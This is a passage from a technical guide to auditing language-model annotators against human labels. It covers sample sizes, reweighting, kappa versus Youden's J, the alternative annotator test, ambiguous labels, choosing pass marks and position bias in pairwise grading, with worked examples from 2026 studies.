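Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. The better the evaluated model is, the more answers people have to read to find enough of its mistakes.

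The formula is unreliable for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. For the annotator that was right about 43 of 45 citations, it would give an upper limit of 101.6%. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable in these cases, runs from 85.2% to 98.8%. Arawjo's statistics package reports nothing based on fewer than 15 human labels.

The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) planned an audit of 480 items about only ten medical questions, 48 per question. If an annotator misunderstands one question, it may misjudge many of the 48 answers. The paper therefore allows for a design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the number of items required:

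$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here *m* is the number of items per question and *ρ* is how strongly the annotator's successes and failures cluster within a question. Even with a *ρ* of 0.05, the design effect would be 3.35, and 480 items would carry about as much information as 143 independent ones. Using more questions with fewer answers each would give more information for the same labelling time.

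### Oversampling and reweighting

Evaluators who need more wrong answers can look among the answers the annotator failed, where wrong answers are common. Of 10,000 answers, the annotator in the worked example would pass 7,800 and fail 2,200. Suppose people label 104 of the passes and 88 of the fails, and the results match the annotator's true error rates.

| | Labelled | People: right | People: wrong | Each label stands for |
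|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator passes | 104 | 96 | 8 | 75 answers |
| Annotator fails | 88 | 32 | 56 | 25 answers |

Calculated directly from the table, sensitivity is 96/128 = 0.75 and specificity is 56/64 = 0.875. Both are wrong because failed answers are overrepresented. Multiplying each count by the number of answers that each labeled answer represents corrects this. The corrected counts are 7,200 right answers passed and 800 failed, which gives a sensitivity of 0.90, and 600 wrong answers passed and 1,400 failed, which gives a specificity of 0.70.

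This design finds 64 wrong answers, where a random sample of the same size would find about 38. The margin on specificity is still about 14 points, because the estimate now depends heavily on the eight wrong answers that the annotator passed, each of which stands for 75 others. The extra fails do reduce the margin on sensitivity, to about 2.5 points.

Measuring specificity more precisely requires finding more of the wrong answers that the annotator passed, and a second annotator can help. Suppose the second annotator would fail 800 of the 7,800 passed answers, and half of those 800 are truly wrong, compared with 200 of the other 7,000. People label 40 of the disputed passes, 120 of the undisputed passes and 40 of the answers the first annotator failed. After reweighting, these 200 labels give a margin of error of about 10 points. Simple random sampling would need about 400 labels to match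 that. The calculation is rough because the 120 undisputed passes will contain only three or four wrong answers. The first annotator's confidence can also be used in a similar way to choose which answers to label.

Sometimes there are too few examples of the rarer verdict to balance a sample. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) balanced its audit of meeting summaries by the annotator's verdict. The annotator had marked about 79% of facts supported, and it had marked only 12 unsupported in the meetings from one source.

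Answers that LLM annotators disagree on are also harder for people to label. In *CulturalRiddles*, people disagreed about accuracy on 27% of the items where two LLM annotators disagreed, 8.4 times the rate on items where the annotators agreed. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that agreement between experts fell from 93% to 60% on texts where the language models disagreed. An audit that oversamples disputed answers should therefore plan for more than one person to label each of them.

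### Two audits from 2026

*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tested whether language models refuse to help with research misconduct. It used 270 scenarios, each in five versions from openly improper to harmless, and collected 21,600 responses from 16 models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each response was a refusal. Three people independently labelled a stratified sample of 1,000 responses, a large audit for this field.

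Each response had three human labels, so the researchers could measure agreement among people and between people and annotator models on the same items. Cohen's kappa between pairs of people ranged from 0.852 to 0.894. Kappa with the human consensus was 0.857 for GPT-5.5 and 0.868 for Claude. The two models agreed more closely with each other (0.942, on the full set of valid responses), which may mean that they share some mistakes. Checking one model against the other instead of against people would have made the grading look more accurate than it was.

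The sample is large enough for an overall verdict but less informative about individual models. Split evenly among 16 models, it gives about 62 responses each, so an agreement rate of 90% for one model would have a margin of error of more than 7 percentage points.

In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) learned more from fewer labels by using a second model to help choose which answers a person would label. They studied how compression affects language models' answers to financial questions, with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the annotator. Claude Sonnet 5 graded 3,000 of the same responses without seeing DeepSeek's verdicts, and the two disagreed on 252. An author then labelled all 252 disagreements and a sample of 252 agreements, following written rules and without seeing either verdict or which model had produced the response.

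Each sampled agreement stands for about 11 responses and each disagreement for one. With these weights, DeepSeek matched the human labels on 91.4% of responses (kappa 0.83) and Claude on 90.0%. Without them, DeepSeek's figure would have been about 76%, because half the labelled responses were disagreements.

The published figures also imply that DeepSeek was wrong on about 6% of the responses on which the annotators agreed. That rate is low, but the annotators agreed so often that these errors make up about 5 percentage points of DeepSeek's 8.6% error rate. Labelling only the disagreements would have missed more than half of its errors.

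The audit had only one labeller, who was also an author, so it did not measure how often a second person would have disagreed. It pooled responses from all the compressed models, which supports an estimate of the annotator's average error rate but not the assumption that its errors are similar for every model.

### Choosing a subset with model labels

A random sample can be unrepresentative by bad luck, especially a small one. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, use labels from other models to avoid unlucky samples. Their method estimates how closely the annotator's ratings track human ratings, using measures such as rank correlation. It works as follows:

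1. The annotator and several other models rate every answer.
2. The evaluator computes the annotator's correlation with each of the other models on the full set and takes the average.
3. The evaluator draws 20 random subsets of the size that people can afford to label, and computes the same average on each.
4. People label the subset whose average is closest to the full-set figure.
5. The annotator's correlation with people on that subset is the estimate.

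Suppose the average correlation between the annotator and the other models is 0.62 across 2,000 answers. One random subset of 50 might give 0.48 and another 0.61. Metric Match would send the second subset to the labellers.

The method assumes that if a subset misrepresents how the annotator's ratings compare with other models' ratings, it will also tend to misrepresent how they compare with people's. This is plausible when the same answers are hard to rate for all the models and for people, and for the same reasons. It is less plausible when the models all make the same mistake. If they all rate confident nonsense highly, their ratings agree on those answers, so comparing the ratings cannot show whether the subset contains the right proportion of them.

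Unell and colleagues tested the method on 15 datasets with four measures of reliability. Its average error was 18.7% lower than random selection's, and it matched random selection's accuracy with 32.5% fewer human labels. When results were averaged over trials, it did better than random selection in 83.8% of comparisons, but in only 65.2% when the task was to decide whether an annotator cleared a fixed threshold. In a medical example, the reduction in expert labelling was worth up to $1,041.67.

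The researchers deliberately gave up unbiased estimation to reduce the typical error, and an answer's chance of entering the final subset is no longer known. The reweighting shown above and the standard margin formula both depend on those chances, so a random or stratified sample is safer for an evaluator who plans to correct the evaluated model's score with the same human labels.

### How many people per answer

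Practitioners often use one labeller. *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025), an entry in a guide to evaluation, recommends that most small and medium-sized companies appoint a single domain expert, such as a psychologist for a mental-health chatbot. This gives the labels a single standard and avoids long arguments. The audit then checks whether the annotator model matches that expert, which may be what the company wants.

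If a single expert labels the answers, that expert's mistakes count as the annotator's errors. Three people labelled each item in *CheckerBench*, and they split on 57 of 600. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, three labellers split on 28 of 297 even after discussing their conflicts. One of the three is outvoted in each two-to-one split, so a labeller chosen at random would differ from the majority on about 3% of answers.

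Even a low rate of labelling error distorts measured specificity when wrong answers are rare. Suppose a labeller mislabels 3% of the answers in the worked example at random. The labeller marks about five of the 160 right answers as wrong. The annotator correctly passes most of those five, but these passes count as errors, so its measured specificity falls from 0.70 to about 0.63 although the annotator hasn't changed.

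With a fixed budget, having more people label each answer means labelling fewer answers. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* treats this as a choice between breadth and depth. As The Decoder summarises the research, evaluations based on a majority vote need many examples with fewer raters, while measuring the range of opinion takes more raters on fewer examples. The usual three to five raters per example are often too few. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026) finds that even five to ten ratings per item are not enough for many common metrics.

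For a pass/fail audit with a clear rubric, a sensible compromise is to collect one label for most answers and three for a random portion and for disputed cases. When people disagree, the evaluator should use the majority label as the reference. If the labelers discuss a case, they should do so without seeing the annotator model's verdict. The evaluator should still keep every individual label from before the discussion, because discussion makes people look more consistent than they were.

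### When few answers have two labels

Evaluators often judge an annotator model by whether it agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. That comparison needs answers with at least two human labels, and many audits have few of them. In *Auto-Features* (2026), a collection of labelled car features, a language model exactly matched a human labeller on 67.2% of tasks, while two people matched on 52.5%. But only 108 tasks had two human labels, while the model had labelled 1,301. *Auto-Features* therefore claims only that the model is as reliable as an additional person.

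If two people both label only a small number of answers, the evaluator can easily make the wrong decision about the annotator. Suppose two people truly agree on 90% of answers and the annotator agrees with people on 86%. With 30 doubly labelled answers, the measured human agreement will fall below 86% about 18% of the time, and the annotator will appear to outperform people. The risk falls to about 7% with 100 answers and about 1% with 300. These figures assume that the evaluator chose the doubly labelled answers at random. If the second person labels only difficult answers, the measured human agreement will be too low and the annotator will look better than it is.

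*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used a workable design in which one expert labelled 320 responses and a second labelled 100 of them without seeing the labels from the first expert or the annotator model. Kappa was 0.54 between the experts and 0.52 between the annotator model and human on the main classification. Without the second expert, the researchers might have attributed the disagreement to the model, when people also found the distinction difficult.

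In *Vintage Code, Modern Judges* (2025), seven people rated explanations of COBOL programs, but no two people rated the same explanation. This makes it impossible to tell a strict labeller from one who happened to receive poor explanations. A study can also plan for overlap and not get enough of it. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, only 60% of items reached the target of three raters, which limited the use of some statistical methods the researchers had preregistered.

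*AltRA-Test* (2026) offers a test for audits in which different people label different answers. Earlier tests of whether a model can replace human annotators, such as the one Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), require a shared panel, but this one does not. About 100 labelled items are often enough. The test cannot detect errors that the annotator model shares with the human labellers.

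### Answers with more than one reasonable label

Some answers have no single correct label. A person may find both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable for a comment, depending on how they read the instructions. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that forcing people to choose one label can lead an evaluator to select the wrong annotator.

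Suppose 100 people label a comment, and 40 choose "toxic" and 60 choose "not toxic", so the majority label is "not toxic". If half of the 60 would also have accepted "toxic", then 70 people consider that label reasonable. A moderator who wants to remove any comment that most people could reasonably call toxic should remove this one. But an audit that compares an annotator model's labels with the majority label would mark the model wrong for flagging it.

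The same 40–60 split could also come from people who each rejected the label they didn't choose. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices show which labels people find acceptable only if the rubric includes instructions for when several fit, so collecting more forced choices without those instructions doesn't help.

The researchers compared eight commercial language models on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh by agreement with the labels people chose when they had to pick just one. When the researchers allowed for multiple acceptable labels and compared decisions about which comments to filter, Mistral Small came first and Claude's consistency with people was 30% worse. The rankings changed because people and models resolve ambiguous cases differently when they have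 to pick one label.

The 30% figure depends on an assumption about which other labels people would have accepted. The datasets contained only forced human choices, so the researchers simulated those other labels. They varied the simulated behaviour over the range they had measured in the language models, and the harm from forced choices grew as ambiguity increased. The models are also old, and current ones may resolve ambiguity differently. The argument about lost information does not depend on the simulation or on the models' age.

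The most direct remedy is to add an option such as "both verdicts are reasonable", with instructions on when to use it. If that is impossible, people can tick every label they find acceptable. An evaluator who already has forced labels can collect both a forced choice and all acceptable labels for each item in a small subset. In the experiments, selecting annotators with 100 such pairs worked almost as well as selecting them with complete information. When only forced labels are available, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the annotator with the full spread of human choices, not just the majority. The evaluator should also decide how to count ambiguous answers before the results come in, since a content filter and a benchmark of factual accuracy may need opposite rules.

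## Measuring agreement with people and deciding whether the annotator passes

Once people have labelled the audit set, the evaluator has to decide whether the annotator matches them closely enough for the job. The agreement rate is a poor basis for that decision, since an annotator that passes every answer can score well on it. Better measures either correct for the agreement two raters would reach by chance or count mistakes on right and wrong answers separately.

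### Kappa, alpha and correlation

Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters get from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Chance agreement is the agreement the raters would reach if each gave verdicts at their usual rate without looking at the answers. In the worked example, people mark 80% of answers correct and the annotator marks 78% correct. By chance, both would mark 0.80 × 0.78 = 62.4% of the answers correct and 0.20 × 0.22 = 4.4% incorrect, so chance agreement is 66.8%. The observed agreement is 86%, which gives a kappa of (0.860 − 0.668) / (1 − 0.668) = 0.58. With only 200 answers, the 95% interval runs from about 0.43 to 0.72.

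Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected if everyone's labels were pooled and dealt out again at random. In the worked example that is 1 − 0.14 / 0.333, which is again 0.58. The two coefficients are usually close for two raters and unordered categories, but alpha can also handle more raters, missing labels and ordered scales. With squared distances on a five-point scale, a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts 16 times as much as one between 4 and 5.

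Correlation measures how closely the annotator's ratings rise and fall with people's. Pearson correlation uses the ratings themselves, while Spearman correlation uses only their order. Neither detects when the annotator rates everything too high or too low by the same amount, so an evaluator who reports correlation should report annotator bias too. Correlation also helps determine how many human labels an annotator can save.

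| Kind of label | Suitable measure | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail with a settled human label | Sensitivity and specificity, summarised by J or balanced accuracy | The summary hides which error is more common |
| Pairwise choice without ties, in random order | Agreement rate, against a chance level of 50% | Allowing ties changes the chance level |
| Several unordered categories | Kappa, or balanced accuracy averaged over categories | Rare categories make the average unstable |
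| Labels from several people, with gaps | Alpha | It describes the whole group, so a poor annotator can hide in it |
| Ratings | Weighted kappa or alpha, or correlation with annotator bias | Correlation ignores a constant shift |

### One annotator, several kappas

Kappa depends on the evaluated model as well as the annotator. In the next table, the annotator from the running example has a fixed sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.70, and only the evaluated model's accuracy changes. The last two columns are for a grader that passes everything.

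| Evaluated model is right | Agreement | Kappa | J | Agreement if everything passes | Kappa if everything passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 86% | 0.58 | 0.60 | 80% | 0 |
| 90% | 88% | 0.47 | 0.60 | 90% | 0 |
| 95% | 89% | 0.34 | 0.60 | 95% | 0 |

When the model improves from 80% to 90%, agreement rises to 88% and kappa falls to 0.47, though the annotator hasn't changed. Both raters now approve most answers, so they would agree on 77.2% by chance, and kappa is the fraction of the remaining 22.8 percentage points that their actual agreement covers.

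Kappa is still useful here because it helps identify the grader that passes everything. At 90%, that grader has a higher agreement rate than the real annotator, but its kappa is 0. However, an evaluator can't use kappa to compare two annotators if one was audited on a strong model's outputs and the other on a weak model's.

### The case for Youden's J

Collot and colleagues argue that evaluators should choose annotators for their intended use, which is usually comparing models. J suits that use because the measured gap between two models equals the true gap multiplied by J, provided the annotator's error rates are the same on both. J also doesn't depend on which verdict counts as "positive". They recommend reporting it as balanced accuracy because people find a scale from 0 to 1 easier to read.

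They object to kappa because it depends on the mix of good and bad outputs, as the table shows, and because it corrects for chance agreement between two fallible raters, which is irrelevant if the reference label is known to be right. They also reject F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged outputs that are truly bad) and recall (the share of truly bad outputs that the annotator flags). F1 ignores the good outputs that the annotator correctly does not flag.

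One of their cases involves two annotators looking for safety violations in 1,000 outputs, of which 83 are real violations.

| | Annotator A | Annotator B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| False alarms, of 917 | 133 | 69 |
| Agreement rate | 85% | 90% |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| J | 0.61 | 0.49 |

B scores higher on agreement and F1, but A scores higher on J. Collot and colleagues did not include kappa in this comparison, but kappa calculated from their counts is also higher for B.

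They then simulated 100,000 choices among three annotators, each of which ranked five models. The annotator with the highest balanced accuracy ranked the models best 75% of the time, compared with 68% for plain accuracy and 62% for F1. They did not test kappa. The simulation drew each annotator's two error rates at random from the whole range between 0 and 1, so about half the candidates were worse than guessing. Real candidates are more alike, so the advantage of balanced accuracy could differ for them.

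When the behaviour is rare, an annotator with a lower J can be better at detecting a gap between two models. J determines how much of that gap remains in the grades but not how much noise surrounds it, and false alarms add noise. Suppose one model breaks the rule in 1% of outputs and another in 3%. For a 95% interval around the expected difference to exclude zero, annotator A would have to grade about 6,750 outputs per model and annotator B about 6,200, so B is slightly better at this task despite its lower J.

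J is still the better default for pass/fail grading when people have settled on one label per answer. Kappa and alpha remain useful for measuring how well people agree with each other, when no one's label is treated as the correct one.

### Agreement and kappa on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 annotators and used kappa to compare agreement on the benchmarks MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench. JudgeBench contains pairs of answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding, with one objectively correct answer per pair, and RewardBench contains pairs of one chosen and one rejected answer.

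| Benchmark | Items | Agreement | Kappa | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | 79–85% | 0.38–0.51 | 39 points |
| JudgeBench | 350 | 65–96% | 0.27–0.88 | 24 points |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | 83–96% | 0.62–0.90 | 10 points |

Norman and colleagues call the gap between raw and chance-corrected agreement "kappa deflation" and recommend reporting the chance-corrected figure as the main result. The correction helps on JudgeBench, where random guessing would agree with the reference on 50% of items. Llama 3.3 70B agreed on 66% and had a kappa of 0.28, while Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 96% and had a kappa of 0.88. The annotators' ranking also changed between benchmarks. The same study tested for effects of answer order and length.

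Part of the 37-point gap between 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.48 on MT-Bench comes from how ties are handled. When Norman and colleagues compute agreement, they leave out comparisons that people called a tie, but their kappa appears to include them. They put chance agreement on the three labels (first answer, second answer, tie) at about one third. With that chance level, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 implies agreement of about 65%, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties included. So about 20 of the 37 points come from including ties, and about 17 from correcting for chance.

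The paper attributes the gap between agreement and kappa to balanced labels, which it says raise chance agreement. But three balanced labels have a lower chance level than two, which makes the gap smaller for a given error rate. With two equally likely labels, the gap equals the error rate, so an annotator with 94% agreement has a kappa of 0.88. Most of the RewardBench gap comes from this effect. We can therefore learn little about an annotator from the size of the gap, and the two figures are comparable only if they cover the same items.

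On MT-Bench, the best annotator models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. The models' kappa was near 0.5. In a sample of 120 comparisons, Calderon and colleagues found that experts agreed with each other 66% of the time, with a kappa of 0.49 (Fleiss's version, for more than two raters).

### The alternative annotator test

The alternative annotator test (alt-test) of Calderon and colleagues uses that comparison with people to decide whether the annotator passes. The annotator passes if it represents a group of people as well as a member of the group does, after allowing for the annotator's lower cost. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla have each labelled the same 100 answers.

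1. Set Ana's labels aside. For each answer, work out what share of the other two people's labels Ana matches, and what share the annotator matches. For ratings, use the distance from the others' ratings instead.
2. Give the annotator a point wherever it does at least as well as Ana, and give Ana a point wherever she does at least as well as the annotator. In a draw, both get a point. If there are 80 draws, Ana is closer on 12 answers and the annotator on 8, the annotator scores 88% and Ana 92%.
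3. Subtract a cost margin from Ana's score. The suggested margins are 0.20 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.10 for crowd workers. With 0.20, the annotator has to beat 72%, and a paired *t*-test on the 100 answers finds that it does (p < 0.001). With 0.10 it would have to beat 82%, and the evidence would be too weak (p = 0.09).
4. Repeat the procedure for Ben and Carla, then correct for having run three tests. The tests depend on each other because they share labels, so the authors use the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false wins among all wins. With three tests and a 5% limit, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.009, the next with 0.018 and the largest with 0.027. If the p-values are 0.0003, 0.015 and 0.04, the annotator beats two people and not the third.
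5. Divide the wins by the number of people to get the winning rate, here 2/3. The annotator passes if the rate is at least 0.5.

The winning rate is too coarse for choosing between annotators, since with three people it can take only four values. Calderon and colleagues instead average each annotator's scores from step 2, which gives the probability that the annotator does at least as well as a randomly chosen person.

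The margin strongly affects the verdict. Above 0.30, almost all the tested models passed on almost every dataset, and below 0.05 almost all of them failed. An evaluator who picks the margin after seeing the results can therefore usually get the desired verdict. Experts get the largest margin because replacing them saves the most money and because their labels are more reliable.

### What the test needs and what it found

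Calderon and colleagues advise using at least three people, though their code, *The Alt-Test*, accepts two. With only two, each person is compared with just one other, so there is no consensus. Each person should label at least 30 items for the *t*-test to be reliable. In the experiments, 50 to 100 items were usually enough with a margin of 0.20, and 100 to 150 with a margin of 0.10.

The researchers tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets, two of which required a model that could read images. The table shows how many passed with a plain prompt.

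| Dataset | What people labelled | People | Margin | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAX | Relation between two words | 8 crowd workers | 0.10 | 2 of 6 |
| LGBTeen | Emotional support from chatbots | 4 experts | 0.20 | 2 of 6 |
| MT-Bench | Pairs of chatbot conversations | 3 experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |
| Framing | Climate articles | 4 trained workers | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| CEBaB-A | Sentiment about aspects of a restaurant | 10 crowd workers | 0.10 | 5 of 6 |
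| SummEval | Quality of summaries | 3 experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |
| 10k Prompts | Quality of prompts | 13 trained workers | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| CEBaB-S | Star ratings of restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.10 | 6 of 6 |
| Lesion | Features of skin lesions in images | 6 trained workers | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| KiloGram | Free descriptions of abstract shapes | 50 crowd workers | 0.10 | 1 of 4 |

Calderon and colleagues report that better prompts raised the number of datasets with at least one passing model to nine. On SummEval, four worked examples in the prompt were enough for two models to pass. The only dataset on which no model passed was MT-Bench, the benchmark behind the claim that model graders agree with people as well as people agree with each other. This does not refute the claim, because a model can fail the test for lack of evidence. GPT-4o did at least as well as a randomly chosen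 expert on 77% of comparisons, but the experts had labelled only about 82 comparisons each.

Results also varied within datasets. On the skin lesions, every model passed on colour criteria, such as the number of colours present, but the models struggled with shape criteria, such as an irregular border. An evaluator who uses several criteria should test the annotator on each one.

For newer models, the best evidence comes from *AltRA-Test*, the version for audits in which different people label different items. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the annotator's, and checks whether alpha falls by more than a tenth of the human disagreement. If people's alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so the mixed group's alpha can fall as low as 0.56. The annotator passes if the fall stays within that limit in at least 95% of the draws.

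The researchers ran 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%) with a standard prompt, and in 95 (47%) with the best prompt for each combination. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on the most datasets, 16 of the 20. One image dataset had independent correct labels, so the researchers could use it to check the test itself. On that dataset, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

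### Where the test can mislead

An annotator that passes the alt-test resembles the people in the audit. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal annotator under their test always gives the majority label, or the average rating if people gave scores. If all three people miss the same subtle error, an annotator loses the comparison if it catches the error but not if it repeats their mistake. Collecting more labels from the same kind of people would not reveal this problem.

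When people disagree widely, every comparison is noisier, so a good annotator needs more items to pass. Wide disagreement also lowers the standard, because a mediocre annotator can outdo people who label carelessly, and someone could deliberately recruit weak labellers to help an annotator pass. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report how well people agreed, and to use a smaller margin and more items when agreement is low. In the simulations for *AltRA-Test*, an annotator that answered at random began to pass when alpha for agreement among people fell below 0.1. The paper recommends applying the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

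A grader that marks every answer right, and so detects no wrong ones, can also pass the original test. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are right and three experts label all 100 correctly. The grader draws with each expert on the 90 right answers and loses on the 10 wrong ones, so it scores 90% against the expert's 100%. With the expert margin of 0.20, it only has to beat 80%. It does so against all three experts (p < 0.001), which gives it a winning rate of 1.

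Something similar happened on SummEval, where people gave 89% of summaries the top score for consistency. Mistral 7B was the only model that gave the top score about as often, and the only one to score well against people on that criterion, although its ratings for the dataset as a whole correlated with theirs at just 0.12. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of their test that gives rare labels more weight, and an evaluator whose data contains few wrong answers should use it. In the example above, weighting right and wrong answers equally would leave the grader 50 points behind each expert. *AltRA-Test* would also reject the grader, because replacing one of the three experts with it would cut alpha from 1 to about 0.46.

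### Catching the labels that people reject

An annotator model can match the majority more often than people do and still fail at the task that matters. Minimal-pair benchmarks use pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical respect. Benchmark authors mark one sentence in each pair as acceptable, then ask native speakers to confirm the choice. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) examines whether language models could confirm it instead.

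The study used 348 English pairs, each judged by about 20 people, and 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, each judged by 12. On 19 of the English pairs and 112 of the French ones, no more than half the judges agreed with the authors' choice. Three models from different developers checked every pair in two ways, by choosing the better sentence and by rating each sentence separately, which gave six validators. A majority vote of the three models' choices was the seventh. Tang and Qu scored these validators, along with groups of one, three and five people, against the remaining judges.

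On the English pairs, the models that chose between sentences agreed with the remaining judges 94–95% of the time, slightly more than a group of five people did (93%). But they caught only 9–20% of the pairs whose label people rejected, while a single person caught 47%. People rejected so few labels that a validator that accepted every label would have agreed with them about 95% of the time.

Measured by F1, no validator was equivalent to more than one human judge in either language. The best validator on the English pairs scored 0.25, compared with 0.24 for one person and 0.33 for three. With only 19 rejected pairs, the difference from three people could easily be chance (−0.08, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.15). The researchers classed this result as a "weak pass" under their preset rules. In French, however, five of the seven validators scored clearly below a group of five people.

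But this conclusion depends on F1, one of the measures that Collot and colleagues reject. When Gemini 3.8 Flash rated the French sentences separately, it caught 75% of the rejected pairs, compared with 49% for five people, but it also raised far more false alarms. The published figures imply a J of about 0.5 for Gemini and 0.45 for the five people, which reverses the F1 ranking. Deleting every flagged pair automatically would also remove the good pairs flagged by mistake, so F1 is the fairer guide for that use. If people recheck the flagged pairs, Gemini's higher recall may be worth the extra work.

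Tang and Qu found that, among pairs whose label people supported, ten open language models were 18.9 points less accurate on those that Gemini's ratings flagged than on the rest. Automatically deleting all the flagged pairs raised the models' scores by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number at random. The filter removed valid questions that the models got wrong, so the benchmark became easier for the kind of system it was meant to test. A replication on Dutch sentences, with the methods fixed in advance, found a smaller effect in the same direction.

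### Setting the pass mark

Evaluators often use a fixed cut-off such as "kappa above 0.6", which is roughly where agreement counts as substantial on a common scale. This cut-off is arbitrary. The annotator in the running example has a kappa of 0.61 if the evaluated model is right 70% of the time and 0.58 if it is right 80% of the time, so it would pass on the weaker model and fail on the stronger one. The interval from the 200-answer audit, 0.43 to 0.72, includes 0.6, so the audit can't show whether the annotator passes. On MT-Bench, even the experts would fail. Calderon and colleagues point out that the field has no established threshold at which a score justifies replacing people.

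The pass mark for an annotator should depend on how its verdicts will be used. Suppose a company sends customers every answer that the annotator passes, and will tolerate 5% of those answers being wrong. When the chatbot is right 80% of the time, the annotator in our running example passes 78 answers in 100, of which 6 are wrong. That is 7.7%, which is over the limit. When the chatbot is right 90% of the time, the annotator passes 84 answers, of which 3 are wrong, or 3.6%, so it is good enough. Kappa falls from 0.58 in the first case to 0.47 in the second, so a cut-off of 0.5 would lead to the wrong decision both times, accepting the annotator in the first case and rejecting it in the second.

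The company can turn its tolerance into a requirement for the annotator. If the chatbot is right 80% of the time and the annotator's sensitivity is 0.90, the annotator's specificity has to be at least 0.81. A measured specificity just above 0.81 could easily be luck, so the audit should show with some confidence that the annotator meets the requirement. If the audit set contains 40 wrong answers, the annotator would have to mark at least 38 of them as wrong for the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval to be above 0.81.

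An annotator used to rank models needs a different pass mark. Say a developer wants to detect an improvement from 80% to 85%, grades 2,000 answers per model, and wants a significant result four times out of five. That takes a J of about 0.7. The annotator in the running example, with a J of 0.6, would detect the improvement about 65% of the time. The developer could reject it, or keep it and grade about 2,800 answers per model, which may cost very little. These figures apply only if the annotator has the same error rates on both models.

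For safety screening, the choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In the example from Collot and colleagues, annotator A caught 16 more violations than B but raised 64 more false alarms, or four for each extra violation caught. A team should prefer A if missing a violation is worse than reviewing four harmless outputs, and B if it isn't. The alt-test suits cases where a model would replace one person in a group of labellers and there is no better standard than the group's own opinion.

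Whatever the annotator is used for, the evaluator should write down the measure, the pass mark and the smallest acceptable sample before looking at the results. In the examples above, several plausible measures lead to different conclusions about the same annotator, so someone who chooses among them afterwards can justify almost any decision.

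## Errors caused by how the grading question is put

An audit tests an annotator model with one prompt, one order of answers and one scale. Changing any of these can change the verdicts on the same answers. An evaluator can find many such errors without human labels by changing something that should make no difference and counting the verdicts that change.

### The order of the answers

In pairwise comparison, some annotators favour the answer in a particular position. Grading every pair twice, once in each order, can reveal this. Suppose an annotator grades 100 pairs this way and picks the same answer both times in 80 pairs, the first position both times in 15, and the second position both times in 5. Its flip rate, the share of pairs where swapping the order changes its choice, is 20%. The first position wins 110 of the 200 comparisons, or 55%, so its position preference is 0.05 above an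 even split. A model whose answers always came first would gain about five percentage points in win rate.

Norman and colleagues measured this preference on MT-Bench and found values from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Newer models did not always have a weaker preference. GPT-5.4's was 0.083, compared with 0.045 for GPT-4o.

Both numbers are needed because flips in opposite directions cancel in the preference but not in the flip rate. MiniMax M2.7 had a preference of 0.020, yet it changed its verdict on 18.1% of pairs. Without ties, the preference cannot exceed half the flip rate. The published figures for Qwen 3 8B, a preference of 0.192 and a flip rate of 0.189, exceed that limit, so the paper probably handles ties or some other detail differently in the two measures. The 0.192 therefore may not mean 19 points of win rate.

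Repeat runs cannot reveal a position preference, because they show the answers in the same order every time. An annotator that always picked the first answer would give the same verdicts on every run. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable annotator despite its strong position preference, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a test-retest reliability of 0.988 with a position preference of 0.125. Repeat runs are still useful as a baseline for the order test. If 5% of verdicts change when the input is identical, some of the flips in the order test are also noise.

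Flips are more common on hard questions. The average flip rate was 9.9% on MT-Bench and 17.3% on the harder JudgeBench, and Llama 3.3 70B's was 7.7% and 25.3%. Small models can be much worse. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Llama 3 8B gave inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of pairs.

The favoured position also depends on the task and prompt. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of the 29 questions that Yagubyan tested. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used news summaries, the same model picked whichever summary came second in 273 of the 329 comparisons where order affected its verdict.

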